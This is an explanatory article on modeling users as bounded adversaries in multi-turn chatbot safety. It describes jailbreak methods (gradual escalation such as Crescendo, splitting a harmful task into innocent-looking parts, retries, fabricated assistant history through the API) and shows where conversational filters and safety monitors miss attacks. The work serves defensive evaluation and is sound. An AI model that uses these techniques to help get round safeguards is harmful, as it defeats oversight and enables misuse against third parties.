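# Modeling the User as a Bounded Adversary in Multi-Turn Conversational Safety

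## What a threat model of a conversation has to specify

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources the attacker has. Computer security engineers write one before they judge whether a system is secure, because a lock that stops a passer-by may not stop a locksmith. Researchers in multi-turn conversational safety use threat models to study whether a chatbot keeps refusing harmful requests when a user spends a whole conversation, or many, trying to get a different answer.

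A claim that a chatbot "stays safe" has no definite meaning unless we know which users it covers, because someone who gives up at the first refusal tests the chatbot very differently from a team that sends a hundred thousand messages. Analysts therefore model the user as a bounded adversary, meaning a person or group that works against the safeguards with limited time, money, knowledge and skill.

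### How a chatbot reads a conversation

The language model that writes a chatbot's replies keeps no memory of its own between one reply and the next. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tells developers that each text-generation request is "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the software sends the earlier messages again together with the new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who call the company's Claude models from their own programs, describes the same arrangement. Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers, which spares the developer the resending, but each new reply still depends on the accumulated text. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write this as

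$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$

where $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the reply, $M$ is the model, and $H_{t-1}$ is the list of all messages and replies before that turn. The first message of a conversation can thus still shape the twentieth reply. A user revising an essay relies on this, and so does a user who is working up to a harmful request.

In an ordinary chat window, the user writes only one side of the conversation history. A developer using the API supplies both sides, and Anthropic notes that the earlier "assistant" messages need not have come from Claude. An attacker with API access can therefore fabricate a history in which the model has already agreed to help, and an analysis limited to the chat window does not cover this attack.

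### Safeguards, jailbreaks and pressure over several turns

Developers protect a model in layers, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) catalogs in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. They add filters, separate classifiers that read the user's input, the model's output or both, and can end an exchange that looks harmful. They also log activity, ban accounts that show malicious intent, and sometimes verify identities or cap the number of queries. NIST warns that a filter's failures may correlate with those of the model it monitors, so the layers may not be fully independent.

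A filter's effectiveness depends heavily on how much of the conversation it reads. Earlier filters of the kind Anthropic uses examined the model's outputs in isolation, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) identifies as a source of vulnerabilities. The newer classifiers evaluate each response in the context of the full conversation. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company limits the compute this requires by screening all traffic with a lightweight probe on the model's internal activations and passing only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads both sides. The whole system increases compute by about 1%.

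A jailbreak is input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. An attempt spread over several messages in one conversation is a multi-turn attack. The pressure on the model usually takes one of three forms, and attackers mix them.

In gradual escalation, the user opens with harmless talk, gets the model to accept a framing, and sharpens the request in small steps. The best-known automated version, Crescendo, builds each step on the model's previous replies. Zhang and colleagues point out that many safety mechanisms work best when the harmful intent is explicit in a single message, and escalation produces no such message until late in the conversation.

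A user who splits up a harmful request may never ask for anything harmful. The attacker divides the task into innocent-looking questions, collects the answers and puts them together elsewhere. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) observes that this attacker does not need to trick the model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) measures how well splitting hides intent. Its benchmark divides 253 harmful tasks for AI agents (models that act through software tools) into three to nine parts each, six on average. Three filter models, which saw each part separately, labeled about 97% of the parts benign. A filter that reads the whole conversation has more evidence, but the user can respond by asking each part in a new conversation. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the threat model covers one conversation or everything an account does.

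Retrying is the crudest of the three. After a refusal, the user rewords the message, goes back to an earlier point in the conversation, or starts again. Replies are partly random, so even an unchanged message can get a different answer. The chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts.

### The five parts

A usable threat model of a conversation has to fix the attacker's goal, permitted moves, budget, knowledge and adaptivity.

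The attacker's goal determines what counts as a failure. NIST distinguishes four goals: disrupting a service, making it misperform, extracting private information, and enabling misuse. Conversational safety mostly concerns misuse, but the analyst has to be more specific than that. Getting one complete answer to one question is a much smaller goal than finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across a range of harmful requests. The analyst must also decide whether a partial answer counts as a failure.

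Permitted moves are the messages the user can send and the other actions they can take. These include choosing between the chat window and the API, editing earlier replies, and deciding how many conversations and accounts to use.

Zhang and colleagues specify the budget as maximum numbers of turns, retries, interactions with the target model and attack strategies. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which deals with attackers who copy a model by training another on its outputs, has a compact notation for the same idea. It describes each attacker by a triple $(Q, D, P)$, where $Q$ is the total number of calls to the model, $D$ the number of distinct prompts available, and $P$ a description of the interface. The triple leaves out the attacker's own computation. Analysts of jailbreaks often do the same by counting only target calls, where one target call is one response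 from the target model. This convention suits a defender, who can see the calls and cannot see what the attacker computes elsewhere, but it hides large differences in the hardware that attacks require.

An attacker's knowledge can range from black-box access, where they see only the model's inputs and outputs, to white-box access, where they also have its weights. An attacker who cannot look inside the system but has read the paper describing its filter falls between the two. The threat model must separately specify whether the attacker is static or adaptive. A static attacker fixes every message before the conversation starts, while an adaptive attacker chooses each message after seeing earlier replies or designs the attack around a known defense.

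Published threat models often leave some of this unspecified. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter that reads the dialogue and warns the model when it detects malicious intent. Its threat model specifies the attacker's goal and that the attacker sees prompts and replies but not the defense, but it sets no budget. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the filter cut the success rate of Crescendo from 88% to 18%, but that of X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and revise the attack together, fell only from 100% to 90%. Both attackers fit the stated threat model, yet the average success rate with the filter across the three attacks tested, 40.7%, is far from either result. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers state what a safeguard must prevent together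 with the threat actors they have in mind and the assumptions they make, which takes almost no effort.

### Three example users

The three users below illustrate the five parts. Their budgets are round numbers, assuming that a person typing by hand gets one reply a minute and that a weekend contains 16 hours of effort.

| | Curious person with ten minutes | Persistent person with a weekend | Funded team with its own AI models |
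|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | See whether the chatbot will answer one forbidden question | Get a complete, usable answer to one harmful request | Find a universal jailbreak |
| Permitted moves | Messages in one chat window | Rewording, restarts and new conversations, all in the chat window | API access, many accounts, conversations in parallel, invented earlier replies |
| Budget | About 10 target calls | About 1,000 target calls | 100,000 target calls or more |
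| Knowledge | Only what the replies show | Public discussions of jailbreaks | Published research on the defense, plus hired subject experts; no access to the weights |
| Adaptivity | Rewords after a refusal | Changes tactics by hand | Uses its own models to improve attacks against this particular defense |

The columns differ in more than scale. A cap on daily messages would greatly slow the persistent person but might never affect the curious one. The team could spread its calls over many accounts, in which case identity checks would matter more than the cap.

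### What an attack success rate measures

Jailbreak tests are usually summarized by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds within a stated budget. These summaries often omit the budget. Zhang and colleagues ran five published attacks on 159 harmful requests, once with each attack's original settings and up to 50 interactions, and once with at most 10 interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, Chain of Attack succeeded on 81.1% of the requests with the larger budget and 45.9% with the smaller. Crescendo's success rate barely changed, at 24.1% with the larger budget and 24.8% with the smaller.

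The choice of judge matters as much, because the judge, usually another language model, decides whether a reply gives the harmful help, and judges differ in what they accept. When Zhang and colleagues kept the larger budget but required three judges to agree, Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 20.8%. With both the small budget and the strict judging, it was 11.3%, below Crescendo's 18.3%, although Chain of Attack had originally looked more than three times as strong as Crescendo.

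Papers also use different denominators for the attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues count the share of requests on which the attack eventually succeeds, whereas Kuo and colleagues divide successful attacks by attempts. If an attack works on exactly one of ten tries for each of 100 requests, its success rate is 10% per attempt and 100% per request. Both numbers are correct, but the per-request rate matters more to a defender whose users can try ten times.

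### The 2024 human jailbreak study

Much of the case for testing whole conversations rests on an experiment in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, were hired to test four defenses built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They had black-box access through a chat interface and could not edit the model's earlier replies or write the opening of its next one. Up to three red teamers worked independently on each of 240 harmful requests. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages.

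*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* reports that human attackers succeeded on 51.7%, 75.4%, 87.9% and 70.4% of the requests, depending on the defense. Its headline claim is that people exceeded 70% against defenses that had reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks, but this is true of only two of the four. People fell short of 70% against the first defense, and the paper's fuller results show that a single automated attack had already succeeded on 35% of requests against the third. The gap between people and automated attacks is still large. On the defense where people reached 75.4%, six automated attacks combined reached 10%, even though two of the six had access to the model's weights and the people did not.

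The published data set contains 537 successful conversations with 2,912 user messages, an average of about 5.4 each. About 92% of the successes on the 240 requests took more than one turn. The average successful attack lasted between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes, depending on the defense, which is longer than the curious person's ten minutes but a very small part of the persistent person's weekend.

We can't attribute the whole gap to the extra turns. The human attackers also had human judgment, more than one person per request and time limits measured in minutes, while the automated attacks were limited by computing steps. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison. They also say real attackers may be more dangerous than their red teamers' results suggest, since a malicious person usually wants a few answers, not 240, and can spend longer on each. A side experiment supports the point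 about time and also shows the value of expertise. It used a model that had undergone special training meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Red teamers without biosecurity experience struggled to recover that knowledge in half an hour, so the researchers lifted the limit. After 240 hours of work in total, the group had succeeded on 51.2% of 43 questions, twice the rate of the six automated attacks combined.

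These figures are dated. The four defenses protected a small model, and the researchers added no separate filters. In *MT-JailBench*, which used a small budget and strict judging, the best of the five attacks succeeded on 25.2% of requests against GPT-5 and 67.3% against the older GPT-4o. Computer Weekly reported that the AI Security Institute's red teamers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, up from minutes in earlier generations of models. The institute could still bypass every system it tested.

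### Worst-case and realistic-attacker analysis

An analyst can use a complete threat model in two ways. In a worst-case analysis, the analyst assumes that the user finds the most damaging permitted message at every turn, and calls the chatbot safe only if it withstands that user. This guarantee must hold against every attacker the threat model allows. In a realistic-attacker analysis, the analyst estimates the risk, as a rate or a probability, from attackers with the resources and habits that real ones probably have. For the persistent person with a weekend, a worst-case analyst assumes that all 1,000 messages are as well chosen as the user's knowledge permits, while a realistic-attacker analyst assumes that they resemble the messages people actually type and estimates how often the attack succeeds.

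## Writing the conversation as a game

A worst-case analyst has to find the most damaging messages a user could send to a model that is choosing the best replies it can. Each side's best move depends on what the other will do next, so the analyst can't solve for one side and then the other. The standard mathematics for this problem is differential game theory, in which two opponents steer one system over time.

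### Pursuit games

Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of differential games at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California, which he joined in 1948. He sketched the basic ideas in a 1951 paper on games of pursuit and addressed the exact definition of such a game in *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954). Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* reports that Isaacs published the theory only in internal RAND papers until his book came out in 1965.

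In Isaacs's best-known example, a fast car that turns badly chases a slow pedestrian who can change direction instantly. The state of the game is the pedestrian's position relative to the car. Each player has a bounded set of moves, because the car can turn only so sharply and the pedestrian can run only so fast. The driver wins if the state reaches the capture set, the positions in which the car has hit the pedestrian. Isaacs wanted to know which starting positions let the driver force this outcome against any defense. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, calls those positions capturable, and calls a position safe if the evader can escape from it whatever the pursuer does. Mathematicians have proved that, in essentially all pursuit games of interest, every position is either capturable or safe.

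The analyst writes the conversation as a pursuit-evasion game, with the user as the pursuer and the model as the evader. The state is the information about the conversation that the analysis uses, and the user's move set contains the messages the analysis allows from that state. The capture set becomes the failure set, which contains the states that count as safety failures. Because time advances in turns, the game is discrete-time and needs no differential equations, so it is easier to write down.

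Isaacs assumes that players always know the exact state of the game. A user with black-box access may not know it, so keeping this assumption may give the modeled attacker more knowledge than most real attackers have.

### The value function and the Isaacs equation

Let $\ell(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, a number that is negative inside the failure set. The value function $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the model can guarantee from $x$ onward when both sides play as well as they can. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the equation it satisfies in discrete time, the Isaacs equation, in a clean form:

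$V(x) = \min\{\, \ell(x),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{d}\ V(f(x,u,d)) \,\}$

Their setting is robotics, where $u$ is the controller's input and $d$ is a disturbance. In a conversation, $u$ is the model's reply, $d$ is the user's next message, and $f$ gives the state that follows from both.

The equation works from the inside out. For each reply the model could give, it uses the user message that leads to the worst next state, and then it uses the reply whose worst case is least bad. The value $V(x)$ is the smaller of that result and the current margin, because a failure at this turn counts even if the conversation recovers later. The model can stay out of the failure set for good if $V(x)$ is zero or more, and the user can force a failure if it is negative.

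The value $V$ can be negative while the current margin $\ell$ is still well above zero. Similarly, a car heading fast toward stopped traffic has hit nothing yet, but past a certain point the driver can no longer brake in time. A filter that checks only whether the current reply is harmful measures $\ell$, but the relevant quantity for a long conversation is $V$.

The order of "max" and "min" matters. The user's choice is nested inside the model's, so the user sees the reply before answering it. Oh and colleagues call this an "informational advantage" for the disturbance. Suppose the model can give one of two replies, and the user has one follow-up that exploits each. A matching follow-up takes the value to −1, and a mismatched one leaves it at 2. A user who reads the reply first always finds the match, so the value is −1. If the user had to commit first and the model could see the choice,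 the model would give the other reply and the value would be 2. The value when the user moves second never exceeds the value when the user moves first, so a guarantee against a user who reacts also covers one who can't. The analysis is conservative, because it treats this state as lost even though a user guessing blind against a model that picks its reply at random would succeed only half the time.

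The user cannot react to replies the model has not yet given. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) states the rule formally: if two sequences of the controller's inputs agree up to some moment, the adversary's responses must also agree up to that moment. A static attacker obeys this rule trivially because it ignores the replies.

In classic pursuit games, the order in which the players move makes no difference, because each player's control changes only that player's part of the state. In a conversation the order matters, because the effect of a message depends on the reply it answers. The analyst therefore has to pick an order. The cautious choice is to have the user move after seeing the model's reply, which is also how people use a chat window.

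### Bajcsy and Fisac's human–AI game

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes applying this approach to generative AI, including chatbots. It presents a framework and a research agenda but no experiment on a working dialogue system. In its running example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless at that turn, but two turns later the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A chatbot that anticipates this would tell the child to take a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

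The full state of their game has three parts: the state of the world, the human's internal state (beliefs and intentions), and the AI's internal state, written $z^{AI}$. The AI has direct access only to the last of these, so Bajcsy and Fisac run the whole analysis on it. For a chatbot, $z^{AI}$ can be the embedding of the conversation, the list of numbers into which the language model encodes the text so far. It changes each turn according to

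$z^{AI}_{t+1} = f^{AI}(z^{AI}_t,\ a^{AI}_t,\ a^{H}_t,\ o^{AI}_t)$

where $a^{AI}$ is the AI's action, $a^{H}$ the human's, and $o^{AI}$ anything the AI observes from outside, such as a web page. This is a convenient choice, because a neural network already computes the update. It also means that the analysis can't use anything about the user that the encoding leaves out.

The privileged failure set contains the states of the world and the human in which a critical need of the human goes unmet, such as when the person is injured or financially ruined. A chatbot often cannot tell whether this has happened, so Bajcsy and Fisac require something weaker, that $z^{AI}$ never enter the inferred failure set $\mathcal{F}^{AI}$. This set contains the internal states in which the AI assesses that the system may be in failure. They list four sources from which the AI could learn this set: rules written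 by designers, common sense absorbed in training, direct feedback from a user (about an allergy, for instance), and needs it infers by watching a particular person.

The needs in question are the user's. With misuse, the people at risk are usually third parties, so the analyst has to add harm to them to the failure set by hand. Two of the four sources, the user's feedback about what counts as harm and a guess at the user's needs, are then nearly useless because the user is the attacker.

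With the failure set fixed, Bajcsy and Fisac define the maximal safe set:

$\Omega^* = \{\, z_0^{AI} : \exists\, \pi^{AI},\ \forall\, \hat\pi^{H},\ \forall\, \tau \ge 0,\ z^{AI}_\tau \notin \mathcal{F}^{AI} \,\}$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. The order of the symbols means that a single AI policy must work against every human policy the analysis allows, at every future time. The set contains exactly the states where the value function $V$ is zero or more. It is "maximal" because $V$ measures the best that any AI policy could achieve, so even a more capable model could not succeed from a state outside the set unless the assumptions changed.

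Their version of the Isaacs equation takes the worst case over the human's actions but an average over the AI's observations. A state with a positive average value can therefore still lead to failure after an unlucky observation. This problem doesn't arise in a plain chat with no outside sources, but it does for agents that read web pages, especially if the attacker wrote one of them.

### The predictive action bound

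The remaining part of the game is the set of actions the human can be expected to take, given the AI's current representation of the situation. Bajcsy and Fisac call this set the predictive action bound, $\hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z^{AI})$. The "min" in the Isaacs equation runs only over this set, which can range from every possible action to only what this user could be expected to type in this conversation.

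The attacker's goal shapes the failure set, while most of a threat model's assumptions about the attacker's moves, knowledge and skill determine which messages belong in the bound. Two analysts can agree on the model, the failure set and the equation but still reach opposite verdicts because they include different messages in the bound.

Engineers in older fields get much of the bound on an adversary from physics. An analysis of aircraft collision avoidance limits each plane's thrust and angle of attack, and no pilot can exceed those limits, whatever their intent. Physics doesn't similarly limit what a user can type. Meta's Llama 3 models use a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words and pieces of words), which allows roughly $10^{51}$ ten-token messages. A safety guarantee covering all of them would be valuable, but a single undiscovered jailbreak would make it false.

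There is therefore strong pressure to narrow the bound, but doing so can be dangerous. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a designer might exclude reckless behavior, such as a person taking a harmful action while aware of the consequences. That assumption is sensible for a child with a microwave, but it also excludes every jailbreaker from the analysis, because jailbreakers knowingly seek harmful results.

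The bound also depends on what the AI believes about the user. If someone spends ten turns establishing that they are a nurse and the AI believes them, the set of messages the analysis guards against shrinks. Bajcsy and Fisac propose prompting a language model for diverse hypothetical user responses, including antagonistic ones, to help construct the set. But sampling favors likely responses and can miss the unlikely ones that attackers look for. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, make the same criticism of robots that plan from a handful of sampled futures, which can miss rare, high-impact outcomes.

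*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) gives a rough measure of this trade-off, using a simulated robot arm and a simulated human reaching for objects on the same table. One controller allowed for any motion the human arm could physically make. Another allowed only for motions that were reasonably likely under a trained prediction model, which reduced the average range in each direction of control from 20 units to about 8. Over 1,000 trials, the narrower bound cut the robot's average finishing time from 2.6 seconds to 1.9, while collisions rose only from 1.4% to 1.9%. Collisions doubled to 3.8% when the simulated human always went for the object the robot seemed to want, behavior absent from the prediction model's training data. That increase is mild, but this human was contrary without searching for the controller's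 weaknesses.

### A worked example

A toy conversation shows how much depends on the bound. The safety margin starts at 5. Each turn, the user's message removes up to 2, and then the model's reply restores 1, the most it can. Any harmful help would come in the reply, so the analyst checks the margin after each one and counts a negative value as a failure.

If the user removes 2 every turn, the margin falls by a net 1 per turn, so after turn $t$ it is $5 - t$. It reaches 0 at turn 5, which is not yet a failure, and −1 at turn 6, which is. With no limit on turns, the user always wins, and a larger starting margin would only delay the failure.

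The user can also have a total budget, which limits how much they can remove over the whole conversation. With a budget of 10 units, they can remove 2 on each of five turns, which brings the margin to 0 and uses up the budget. With 12, they can remove 2 more on a sixth turn and bring the margin to −1. A budget of 11 gets them no further than 10, because removing 1 in a turn only cancels the reply's effect.

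Finally, suppose the user can remove at most 1 unit per turn. Each reply restores what the user removed, so the margin is 5 after every turn, and no total budget is enough for the user to succeed.

| Most the user can remove per turn | Total budget | Lowest reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unlimited | No lower limit | Failure at turn 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | Safe |
| 2 | 12 | −1 | Failure at turn 6 |
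| 1 | Any | 5 | Safe |

The total budget matters only if the per-turn limit is greater than what the chatbot can restore. In that case, the budget determines whether a user can break the chatbot. An analyst who estimates the per-turn limit at 1 when it is actually 2 will report that nobody can break the chatbot, although a patient user will break it in six turns.

A budget also changes what the state has to contain. Suppose the margin is 2. A user with 5 units left can bring it down to 0 and no further, while a user with 6 left can reach −1. The transcripts may be identical, so the margin alone can't settle whether the conversation is safe. The analyst has to make the state a pair $(m, b)$, the margin and the remaining budget, and the Isaacs equation becomes

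$V(m,b) = \min\{\, m,\ \min_{a} V(m - a + 1,\ b - a) \,\}$

where the user's removal $a$ can be 0, 1 or 2 but no more than $b$. (The "max" has gone because the reply always restores 1.) The solution is $V(m,b) = m - \lfloor b/2 \rfloor$, with the brackets meaning "round down". Starting from a margin of 5, it gives 0 for budgets of 10 and 11 and −1 for 12, as before. Each pair of units in the user's pocket is worth one unit of margin before the user has typed anything.

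A defender can't read $b$ from the conversation, so its value has to come from an assumption about the user or from a limit that the defender enforces. A cap of five turns would have the same effect here as a budget of 10.

### The safety filter

Knowing which states are safe doesn't by itself protect anyone. Playing the safest move at every turn would protect people, but Bajcsy and Fisac point out that such a system would be overcautious and of little use. If avoiding failure were the only aim, they note, we could leave the AI switched off. They instead use a safety filter, a device borrowed from robotics that lets the AI do its normal work and steps in as late as possible.

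The filter has a fallback policy, which aims only to avoid catastrophe and ignores the task. A safety monitor checks each action the AI proposes and computes whether the fallback could still keep the system safe afterward. If it could, the intervention rule lets the action through. Otherwise, the rule replaces the action, for example with the fallback's own choice. Bajcsy and Fisac's main theorem is that if the AI starts in a state from which the fallback works, the filtered system never enters the inferred failure set, whatever the AI's normal policy proposes and whatever the human does within the predictive action bound. This holds even with a poor fallback, though the filter then intervenes more often, but the monitor must predict correctly whether the fallback will succeed. If the game is solved exactly, the filter intervenes only when necessary.

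Waiting that long allows more helpful replies, but it uses up the margin that would have covered a mistake about the user. In the toy conversation, suppose the user can remove 1 per turn, and the model can choose between a cautious reply that restores 1 and a more helpful one that restores nothing. The filter permits helpful replies as long as the margin stays at 0 or above. If the user removes 1 every turn, the margin falls from 5 to 0 in five turns, and the filter then holds it there with cautious replies, as the theorem guarantees. But one message that removes 2, which exceeds the assumed bound, now causes a failure. Had the model been cautious throughout, the margin would still have been 5, and the same message would have reduced it to 4.

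Oh and colleagues saw what looks like the same brittleness in a simulated four-legged robot, where the value function was a learned approximation. Against an adversary trained to knock the robot over, a filter that switches at the last moment kept it safe in 38% of 50 trials, compared with 16% with no filter. A filter that limits how fast the worst-case margin may shrink kept it safe in all 50. A designer can also keep the switch and set its threshold above zero.

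A chatbot can nearly always decline a dangerous request, whereas a self-driving car at speed has no equivalent option. If declining always worked, it would be a perfect fallback, and every conversation that had not already failed would be safe. The toy model excludes this case by fixing the reply's restoring power at 1. In practice, refusal may depend on the same model the user has been trying to manipulate. A separate monitor could end the conversation instead, but it would have to recognize the reply that would complete the harm without cutting off large numbers of ordinary users. Refusing can also be unsafe, for instance when the user is in danger and needs an answer.

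### A filter for AI agents

A conversation modeled as a game has too many dimensions to solve exactly. Bernhard put the practical limit for most differential games at three or four state dimensions. In a small language model, the text describing a simple driving scene becomes 370 lists of 1,024 numbers each, or nearly 380,000 dimensions.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, got around this by learning an approximate value function with reinforcement learning, through trial and error in a simulator. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which they called ReGuard, to act as both monitor and fallback. In the main test, a language model steers a car past two obstacles using only a written description of the scene. The model fails if the car hits something or leaves the road.

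With ReGuard driving, 77.3% of runs reached the goal safely, compared with 85.2% for a controller that could see the true positions and 39.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, given a prompt and minimal reasoning time. Stronger models have appeared since. A more informative comparison used a monitor trained to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. Even when Pandya and colleagues paired that monitor with a good recovery policy, success barely improved, because by the time it raised the alarm the car could no longer avoid the obstacle. A conversational filter that judges one message at a time could have the same problem with harm that builds up over several turns.

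The shopping test was much smaller. An agent had to get a cart under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and its untrained base model succeeded from five. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven, so we can conclude little from this test.

In a third test, the AI only gave advice, and another language model played the driver. When this simulated driver had no special personality, ReGuard's interventions raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard adapted by stressing the danger and putting the instruction in capitals. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct maneuver, so this part tested persuasion rather than foresight.

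Pandya and colleagues' main value function is

$V(z_0^{AI}) = \max_{\pi^{AI}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$. There is a "max" over what the AI does and a "min" over time, but no "min" over what anyone else does. A footnote relates the case of an uncertain state to the older minimax theory, and the experiments stay with the simpler version. Nobody in the simulations is trying to cause a failure. The obstacles stand still, the cart just sits there, and the most difficult driver is hard to convince but not hostile.

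The experiments therefore leave open how such a filter would hold up against a user who looks for its errors. In ReGuard, the monitor caught only 56% of the proposed actions that led to situations from which its own fallback could not recover. An adversary would seek out the other 44%, which a car on a fixed road encounters by chance.

The training method has a related weakness. Pandya and colleagues discount the future by 1% per step so that standard algorithms can solve the equation. A failure 69 steps away therefore carries about half the weight of an immediate one. This matters little over a short stretch of road, but in a long conversation it would favor a patient attacker. They offer no formal guarantee but suggest that statistical checks after training could supply one.

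### Weak points of the formalism

In ReGuard's two main tests, the margin is measured in natural units, either meters to the nearest obstacle or dollars left in the budget. Language has no such unit. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but can reverse the meaning, and two requests for the same dangerous fact may share no words. Seo and Bajcsy explain why the obvious substitute, distance between the model's internal representations, can mislead even in robotics. States that are close together in a learned representation may correspond to physically impossible outcomes, and a learned model may rate nonsensical states as likely. In their example, a car's steering sometimes reverses. Driving straight is safe because there is no turn to reverse, but a badly chosen set of disturbances includes an imaginary swerve into the obstacle, which makes the safe choice look dangerous. The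 5, 2 and 1 in the toy conversation are stipulated, and any certified limit on what one message can do needs a margin with meaningful units.

The failure set is usually learned too. In the robot filters that *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes, the margin function is a classifier trained on observations labeled as failures. Its score can correctly show which side of the failure boundary a state is on without measuring how far the state is from that boundary. An attacker can also win by finding a true failure that the classifier scores as safe, in which case the filter's guarantee holds but the harm still happens. Splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions works this way. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned systems to support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and warn that even high-confidence assurances leave room for very rare events with dramatic consequences.

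The bound on the user is an input to the Isaacs equation, so solving the equation doesn't test whether the bound is right. Roboticists can estimate such a bound. Seo and Bajcsy calibrate theirs with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to size a set so that it contains the true outcome at a chosen rate. On a real robot arm, the resulting filter cut failures from 44% to 13%. But the method assumes that future disturbances will resemble the ones in the data. That is reasonable for an oily spatula, one of their examples, because the oil doesn't change in response to the calibration. A user who learns which messages the bound covers can write one outside it. The analyst therefore needs some further reason to believe that a bound calibrated on last month's conversations covers an attacker who has studied the filter.

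## Limiting what the user can do in one turn

An analyst who can't estimate the bound on the user from data can assume one instead. If the user can send only messages from a small, well-defined set, the analyst may be able to prove how likely the chatbot is to stay safe over a given number of turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, with a user who can make only small character edits to messages fixed in advance.

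### Certified robustness over k turns

Liu and colleagues model the conversation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, a reinforcement learning model in which an adversary slightly corrupts what a decision-maker observes at each step. The state $s_t$ is an embedding of the conversation so far, and the embedding space has a safe region and an unsafe one. Each state has a reference message, and the attacker may send any message that differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions. The model then gives a partly random reply, and the conversation moves to a new state. The attacker is adaptive because it sees the current state before choosing its next message, but it has very few messages to choose from.

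The k-turn certified robustness is the probability that all $k$ turns stay safe against whichever permitted attacker makes that probability lowest:

$\rho_k = \inf_{\nu \in \Pi_\epsilon} \Pr[\,s_1, s_2, \dots, s_k \text{ are all safe}\,]$

Here $\nu$ is an attacker's policy and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the set of permitted policies. Both this definition and the Isaacs equation take the worst case over the user, but the Isaacs equation also optimizes the model's reply, while this definition holds the model fixed.

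There are far too many policies to check one by one, so Liu and colleagues look for a number that $\rho_k$ can't fall below. Let $p$ be the chance of getting through one turn from the worst safe state against the worst permitted message. The chance of getting through two turns is the chance of surviving the first, times the chance of surviving the second given that the first went well. Both factors are at least $p$ wherever the attacker has steered the conversation, because $p$ already assumes the worst state. Repeating the argument gives the naive bound:

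$\rho_k \ge p^k$

With $p = 0.95$, the bound is 0.60 at 10 turns, 0.36 at 20 and 0.08 at 50. A developer who wants to be 90% sure of safety could allow only two turns. Allowing 20 turns at the same level would require a $p$ of about 0.995, which means that even the worst message in the worst state could cause a failure only about once in 190 tries.

### Modes and safety persistence

The naive bound is pessimistic because it is calculated as if every turn were the worst one. Liu and colleagues' first remedy is to divide the state space into regions called modes, which they find by clustering the embeddings of ordinary conversations. A turn that stays within a mode has that mode's safety rate, and a switch between modes has a separate rate. In their example, turns within a mode are safe with probability 0.98 and switches with probability 0.7. A 20-turn conversation with three switches has a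 bound of $0.98^{17} \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.24$, twice the naive bound of 0.12 for $p = 0.9$.

These numbers are inconsistent. A switch is also a turn, so if the worst turn of any kind is 90% safe, no switch can be only 70% safe. Using 0.9 for switches fixes the example and raises the bound to 0.52. However, if the attacker can switch modes at every turn, the bound falls back to $0.9^{20}$, the naive bound. The whole gain comes from assuming that the attacker switches at most three times, which further restricts the move set, even though a user in a chat window can change the subject with no effort.

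The other remedy is a property called safety persistence. A system has $(\alpha, \beta)$-safety persistence if, from every safe state and against every permitted attacker, the next state has a probability of at least $\beta$ of both being safe and keeping at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the current safety margin. The safety margin is the distance to the unsafe region. It follows that $\rho_k \ge \beta^k$.

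A slightly weaker version gives a convenient estimate of how long a conversation can run. The chance of failing on any one turn is at most $1-\beta$, so the chance of failing somewhere in $k$ turns is at most $k(1-\beta)$. If the developer will accept a failure probability of $\xi$, the conversation can last

$k_{\max} = \lfloor \xi / (1-\beta) \rfloor$

turns. With $\beta = 0.98$ and a 10% target, this gives 5 turns. Liu and colleagues contrast it with the single turn that the naive bound allows when $p = 0.9$.

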